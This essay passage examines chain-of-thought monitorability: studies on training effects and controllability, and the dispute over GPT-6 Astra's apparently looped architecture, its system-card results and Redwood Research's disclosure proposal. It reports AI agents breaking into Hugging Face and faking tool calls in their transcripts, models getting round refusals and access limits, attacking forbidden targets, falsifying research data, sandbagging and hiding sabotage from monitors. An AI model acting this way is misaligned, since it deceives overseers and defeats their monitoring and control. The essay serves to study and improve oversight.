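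The essay also discusses o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI had recently released. It attributes o1's gains to rewarding each step of the chain of thought. According to the essay, this improved o1's reasoning and quadrupled its safety score on a difficult test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI has since committed to not putting direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its leading models, because a model might learn to write steps that look good instead of steps that reveal its reasoning. A method can therefore have a negative tax by one proxy, such as resistance to jailbreaks, while reducing another, monitorability.

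Most of this evidence concerns training and would help to rank architectures only if the same training demanded more of one than of another. The essay also expresses hope for new architectures. It speculates that the human brain runs algorithms for empathy and for modelling other minds, and that an AI built around similar algorithms would be both more capable and less inclined to harm people, but there was no such system to measure.

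### Paying for more written reasoning

A developer can often get the same performance from a large model that writes little or a smaller model that writes more. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, points out that the smaller model is then usually easier to monitor. Engels and colleagues took the tests they ran on DiffusionGemma from this paper. The added burden of using the smaller model is called the monitorability tax.

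In a made-up example, a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves 70% of a set of problems with 200 tokens of reasoning each. A smaller model uses 4 units per token and needs 1,000 tokens per problem to solve the same share. The large model therefore uses 2,000 units per problem and the small one 4,000, so the monitorability tax is 2,000 units, or 100%. If the small model solved only 69%, the tax would also include that one-point drop.

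This matched-capability comparison shows that two equally capable systems can differ in monitorability. The systems differ in size and in how much they write, not in the kind of architecture. Architecture could still matter, because a design that does most of its reasoning in hidden states might gain little from writing more. A developer who wanted readable reasoning from it would then have to give up more performance or have it generate a much longer text.

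### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn to use their chains of thought through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Early in this training, monitorability often improves without anyone aiming for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) investigated whether the improvement is a by-product of growing capability.

They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-weight model from DeepSeek, on mathematics, programming, science or instruction following, and on mixtures of these. Like Wang and colleagues' tests of looped models, most of theirs checked whether a monitor could tell when a hint in the prompt had affected the answer. Their main score is

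monitorability = share of affected answers the monitor catches × share of unaffected answers it clears.

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% gives a score of 0.6. Unlike Wang and colleagues' score, this one penalises false alarms.

Capability rose steadily in most of the training runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and kept changing sign. In the DeepSeek model, the two rose together on mathematics and often moved in opposite directions on other subjects. In Qwen, they moved in opposite directions on mathematics and together on programming. The DeepSeek model trained only on instruction following became easier to monitor but much worse at its tasks.

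The choice of training data mattered more. The table gives the highest monitorability each model reached:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Mathematics, programming and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| The three subjects first, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

The results in the last row come after 1,200 steps of training and the others after 800, which may account for some of its lead. Better instruction following didn't explain the gains, since among models without this training, the better instruction followers were not reliably easier to monitor. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. After that, training on mathematics alone slightly reduced monitorability.

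Other training choices had equally large effects. The DeepSeek model's average monitorability was 0.39 when it was trained on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 when it was trained on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that seldom finds the right answer gets too little reward to develop consistent reasoning habits. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, though the model did slightly better at its tasks. This doesn't contradict the advice to choose a smaller model that writes more, because that advice concerns how much a finished model writes, while the limit here applied during training.

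Both models were also harder to monitor on harder questions. That is surprising if hard problems force a transformer to write its reasoning down, as Korbak and colleagues argue. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that the models couldn't solve these problems, so they relied on the hint without explaining how. Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory applies only to problems that a model can solve by writing out its reasoning.

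The score may overstate some models' monitorability. Models with high scores attended more to the prompt and, unexpectedly, less to their own reasoning when they wrote the answer. Since the tests work by changing the prompt, a model could mention the hint because it stays close to the prompt, even if its reasoning has little influence on its answer. The researchers also changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. This measure mostly agreed with the main score in Qwen, but in the DeepSeek model the agreement varied by subject.

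Xiong and colleagues call monitorability "orthogonal" to capability, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They compared versions of the same two models at different points in training, so capability varied only as much as it can within one training run. The models in *Safetywashing* ranged from half a billion weights to well over a hundred billion. Two quantities can be almost unrelated over a narrow range and closely related over a wide one. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill much better across the whole population than within a professional league. The study by Xiong and colleagues is better evidence that training can nearly double monitorability without any change of architecture.

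### Whether models can control their reasoning

A monitor can fail even when a model writes a great deal, if the model can control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measures this ability by adding an instruction about the chain of thought to problems from existing benchmarks. The instruction might be to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or end every sentence with a given word. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that obey the instruction.

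Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on more than 13,000 such tasks. The models generally understood what they had to do, and often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. An automated search found prompts that increased control, but these worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

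Controllability rose with some ways of making a model more capable and fell with others. In two families of open-weight models, it was higher in larger models, although the effect levelled off. It was lower in models that reasoned for longer. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell to less than a tenth of its starting value during reinforcement learning on mathematics. A correlation between controllability and capability across many models would therefore depend on how developers had made the models capable, and could change sign when developers changed their methods.

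The test is a stand-in for the concern that a model with bad goals could disguise its reasoning to evade a monitor. A model could be bad at writing in lowercase, which is harmless, but good at leaving out an incriminating detail. OpenAI calls the test an early warning and began reporting the scores with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, brought the influences on monitorability together. The authors, all at OpenAI when they did the work, studied the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data on two proxies:

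- No-CoT capability is how well a model performs when it answers without writing any reasoning.
- CoT controllability is how well it can control the content and style of the reasoning it does write.

Either ability alone might be enough to hide a harmful plan from a monitor, so a low score on one is reassuring only if the score on the other is also low.

Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model (the model after pretraining) has lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale towards more intelligent systems, but they described both proxies, reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability, as imperfect.

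Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is on average. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. Pretraining loss is a standard measure of capability, and developers devote most of their pretraining effort to lowering it. The result therefore means that one important component of monitorability gets worse as capability improves.

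The finding about architecture suggests the opposite. If some design changes improve no-CoT reasoning and others don't, then two designs with the same perplexity could do different amounts of reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) likewise treats architecture as adding to the effect of perplexity, and gives looped transformers, the reported design of GPT-6 Astra, as the example. The post collects evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what models can later do without written reasoning. It urges every leading company to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has, using the no-CoT time horizon. This is the length of task a model can manage without writing its reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person.

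Published figures of this kind would let outsiders make a version of the comparison that Redwood Research proposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary transformers with perplexities of 8, 7 and 6 have no-CoT time horizons of 2, 4 and 8 minutes. A new design with a perplexity of 7 and a horizon of 8 minutes would have twice the horizon that its pretraining loss predicts. That factor of two would measure the effect of the design, or at least of whatever else was new about the model, with capability held fixed.

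Perplexity figures from different companies may still not be comparable, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens. A new design usually arrives in a model with new training data, which could also have taught it to answer without writing. A developer can control for this by training both designs on the same data, but people who see only the released models can't.

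The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability is compatible with OpenAI's own result from March, in which such training sharply reduced it. The November finding doesn't imply that the training always increases controllability, and the March result came from a single small model given reinforcement learning only on mathematics. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues found that instruction following and science had different effects on monitorability. A trend in either proxy therefore can't be assumed to continue when the training changes.

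The November conclusion is also more pessimistic than Xiong and colleagues' weak correlations would suggest. Xiong and colleagues tested whether a monitor detected a hint's influence in small models that still wrote out their reasoning, whereas Pachocki and colleagues measured abilities that would let a model defeat a monitor if it used them. A model could become steadily better at reasoning without text and still write out all its reasoning, by default or because its training rewarded that. Its monitorability would then look stable until it had an incentive to stop.

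Training can make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues tried their method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, one through training to shorten them, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on invented documents. Monitorability improved in all three. It also improved in models that had not been degraded, where monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. Models can therefore become easier to monitor without becoming less capable, at least while they still write out their reasoning.

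So far, the trend in leading models is in the other direction. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that its pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Each new model is usually more capable than the last and also differs in training and sometimes in architecture. A decline between releases can't show how much each of these differences contributed, which a developer would need to know to reverse it.

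## The public dispute over the architecture of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra was also more capable, was trained differently, and, according to a news report two days earlier, had a new architecture. Safety researchers argued about how much the architecture mattered, but people outside OpenAI had little evidence to settle the question.

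### The report and the reply

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* said that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but meant it would reveal less of its "thinking". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, and that the technique was recurrent depth, the design used in looped transformers. The report compared OpenAI's approach to that of Huginn, a looped model trained with an average of 32 loops, and said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

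The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that this, if true, might be the single worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, was concerned because reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the few ways to find out what had happened.

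Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and blamed confused reporting for the alarm. He added that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, but that this monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

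OpenAI had therefore confirmed a limit on Astra's depth, but not that Astra has loops. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny the loops either, and that OpenAI answered a request for details by referring to the same post. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the claim that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. Kahn, however, treats the looping as a fact. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, considers it highly likely but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

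### What looping does to a chain of thought

Looped transformers such as Ouro produce readable chains of thought, as other reasoning models do, so Kahn is wrong to write that their only readable output is the final answer. Raschka suggests that The Information may also have misunderstood the method, because reusing layers does not in itself suppress any text.

Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice for each token, so it takes as many layer steps as an ordinary 44-layer transformer. In both models, the 22nd step passes the 23rd a list of unlabelled numbers that nobody can read as text. The looped model uses the same weights for both halves, which saves memory but not much computation. After the last step, either model writes a token, and it can write as many tokens of reasoning as the problem requires.

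How hard a model is to monitor depends on how many steps it takes between tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written just before the release, argues that a model with 32 layers looped twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 different layers. The looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the weights restricts what it can compute. But if the same 32 layers ran 64 times, the model would take 2,048 layer steps per token, 32 times as many as the 64-layer model.

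Pachocki's figure limits how many loops Astra can have. The post's guess is three or four, which assumes that one pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (an invented number), Astra could take at most 240 layer steps per token, enough for three passes through 80 layers or four through 60.

Even a few extra loops might let a model write less, because it can do more computation before each token. Raschka replies that making an ordinary model larger has the same effect. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so its reasoning is shorter. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to perform similarly, and Raschka doubts that Sol's lower token use worries anyone very much. He also thinks that most of Astra's improvement came from better training and data.

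This is a good reason not to treat short chains of thought as evidence of looping, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. In OpenAI's tests, models are generally easier to monitor when they write more, so Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna when the two perform equally well, even if nobody complained about it.

### Whether the number of loops will grow

The critics' best reply to Pachocki came from Greenblatt, who pointed out that the statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary transformer has to train one, which makes pretraining slower and more expensive. But a developer can train a looped model mostly with few loops and then run it with more, as Huginn's developers did when they ran it with 64.

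it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* reports a similar view from Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. Shlegeris did not know whether Astra's chain of thought was much harder to monitor than those of earlier models, but thought that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence enough to destroy monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, added that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

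Greenblatt wanted to know three things:

- whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth and get better performance, perhaps after a little fine-tuning
- whether Astra's ability to reason without writing was well above the trend
- whether the new architecture would make it natural to increase depth enormously in a future model.

Published experiments give mixed evidence on whether many loops are worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Huginn improved little on a test of everyday situations after about eight loops, but further loops continued to help with mathematics and programming. According to an AI-written literature summary in the post on Astra, the largest looped model published so far has 20 billion weights and uses two loops.

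The incentive to add loops also depends on how much computation they save. Kahn reports that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a more careful comparison, SMELT, which held computation per token, total size and memory use roughly equal. SMELT estimated that a model that runs half its layers twice needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. Even 7% is a lot of money at OpenAI's scale, but it is a much weaker incentive than Kahn's figures imply. The estimate also covers only a single repetition of half the layers, so it is not evidence about the value of hundreds of loops.

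Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. One proposed standard counts a model as relying on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without producing readable tokens. A single pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a looped GPT-3 could run 250 times per token and still meet the standard. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects to such generous limits. Irving has asked experts on circuit complexity, who all think a depth limit has to be very low to achieve much.

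Two rough estimates in the post show why even a doubling of depth is hard to interpret. In the first, 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's no-CoT time horizon, the length of task it can manage without written reasoning, so doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. In the second, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one test of secret sabotage. Twice the depth might therefore allow much more hidden reasoning but only a little more evasion. Both estimates are for additional layers, and repeated layers would probably help less, according to the post.

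The Hugging Face break-in made some researchers think that evasion takes less hidden reasoning than they had assumed. The agents had faked tool calls (requests to run a program) in their own transcripts. An agent that can do this needs only enough hidden reasoning to plan the fakes. It can then use them to hide its actions or to gain more time to think unobserved. The post suggests that twice GPT-4's depth is probably too little to plan the fakes reliably, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough.

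### Better aligned and harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on many tests of behaviour. The table shows some of them, and the last row is a test of how well the models control their chains of thought. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
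| Attacked a forbidden target during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a serious misalignment flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its chain of thought | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The flags for coding work come from 54,218 real tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI had Sol and Astra each continue the tasks in a simulation, and Astra got 34 serious flags to Sol's 73. But the monitor that assigned the flags relied partly on the models' chains of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor might flag it less often for equally bad behavior. The first and third rows are stronger evidence of better alignment, because retrying a forbidden command or attacking a server is visible in the model's actions.

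In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the difference, but the models may have recognised some tests without writing it down.

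Outside evaluators were cautious too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it.

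Astra was harder to monitor than Sol in most respects. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often absent or nearly absent, so a monitor reading them caught less. Most of the difference disappeared when the comparison was made at equal length, but it persisted in a few tests. In one, on health questions, a change to the prompt influenced Astra's answer, but its reasoning presented the answer as independently reached. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

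Astra could also do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests suggested that its time horizon without a chain of thought might be about ten times theirs. Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning, as OpenAI had instructed. When told to think about something other than the question, it described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered the question correctly.

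When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without a specialised monitor noticing, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. The risk may therefore be mostly limited to harmful tasks that need little reasoning, though Astra can do more of those than Sol could. OpenAI released the model because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

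If these results are right, Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Someone who used monitorability as a proxy for alignability would have ranked Astra below Sol, even though OpenAI had made Astra behave better. But people now have to rely more on Astra continuing to behave well when nobody can check its reasoning.

### Separating the possible causes

Astra's monitorability could have fallen because of its architecture, its training, its greater capability or some combination of these. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. Its finding that controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning supports this, since the architecture presumably stayed the same. Still, a different architecture might have responded less to the same training, and a single training run can't show whether it would have.

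OpenAI's statement also covers only controllability. The system card doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of Astra's better performance without written reasoning, and Pachocki and colleagues' November study lists some architectural changes among the things that improve it. That performance may be connected to controllability, since OpenAI found that the two rose together. So even if Pachocki is right that monitorability is generally declining for reasons that don't depend on architecture, architecture may still have contributed to Astra's decline.

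Comparing Astra with GPT-4 also doesn't show how much changed between Sol and Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If Sol had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, Astra is three times as deep as Sol. At the rate depth has grown in open-weight models, even doubling it would take years. They conclude that the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

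The rough rule about layers also suggests that depth could explain the whole increase. If 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon, a tenfold increase takes about 2.4 times as many layers, which is within the range that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But better pretraining could explain the increase equally well.

Comparing two models can't show how much of the difference in their time horizons comes from architecture and how much from training. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Sol has a no-CoT time horizon of 4 minutes and Astra has one of 40. If the new architecture and the new training each multiply the horizon by some factor, the two factors multiply to 10. The architecture might account for a factor of 5 and the training for 2, or the other way round. A third model, with Sol's architecture and Astra's training, would separate them. If its horizon were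 20 minutes, the training would account for a factor of 5 and the architecture for 2.

OpenAI could train such a model on a smaller scale. If Astra has loops, OpenAI could also run it with fewer of them and see whether its chain of thought becomes longer and more informative, as researchers did with Ouro. Outsiders can't do either without the weights. They also can't read most of the raw reasoning, which OpenAI has hidden from users since its first reasoning model, o1. Apollo had access to Astra's chain of thought for two days but had no access to Sol's, so it had to compare the rate at which Astra mentioned being tested with the rate for an older model, GPT-5.5.

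The comparison at equal length suggests that Astra is harder to monitor mainly because it writes less, and only in some tests because what it writes is less revealing. But this result fits Raschka's explanation, that a more capable model needs fewer words, as well as it fits looping. Matching the length of the text also doesn't match capability, since Astra can solve more problems than Sol with the same number of tokens.

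Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the release as a whole made OpenAI's best model harder to monitor. If they trust Pachocki's figure, they can also rule out the most worrying architectures, in which unread reasoning continues across thousands of tokens. But they can't tell how much of the decline in monitorability the architecture caused, which another developer would want to know before copying it.

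### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

A week after the release, Redwood Research published its proposal for what companies should disclose. It asks for three things:

1. Companies should regularly publish figures on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, such as their opaque serial depth, and have outsiders verify them.
2. They should share their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Independent experts should see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.
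3. They should publish a policy that says which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood includes unreleased prototypes so that public research can keep pace with new designs, and because a company can more easily abandon an architecture before building a product on it.

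Architectures are valuable secrets, so Redwood suggests a form of verification that doesn't reveal them. The outside evaluator could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements directly to the evaluator. Pachocki's figure is no substitute for a multiple of a public model's depth, because GPT-4's depth is secret and the post didn't explain how OpenAI made the comparison.

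For the second request, Redwood proposes tests in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Experimenters would first ask the model to avoid detection, then search for better prompts, and then fine-tune it to evade the monitor. The fine-tuning matters because a model might hide its ability when it is only asked. Two architectures could look equally monitorable after a simple request, but one could become much better at evasion after a little training, an important difference that the simple test would miss.

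OpenAI has published some of the relevant evidence. The system card reports Astra's monitorability in detail, including unfavourable results, and the November study examines the effects of architecture and training. Kahn reports that Pachocki also promised more details of Astra's architecture. These disclosures mostly concern the second request, but the September dispute was about the first.

The idea that developers should take responsibility for this was already familiar at OpenAI. Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the European Union's code of practice this report takes the form of a filing to the EU's AI Office.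 Public reporting is less complete. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, and found that none covered all four of the indicators they recommend.

A participant in an earlier discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, argued that tests of monitorability alone would make models look safer than they are, and suggested that companies make commitments about both monitorability and architecture. Greenblatt's dial shows why both are useful, because a test of Astra as OpenAI runs it today can't show how monitorable it would be with ten times as many loops. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies could also report the greatest depth at which they could readily run a model and still have it perform well. This would answer Greenblatt's first question without revealing the design.
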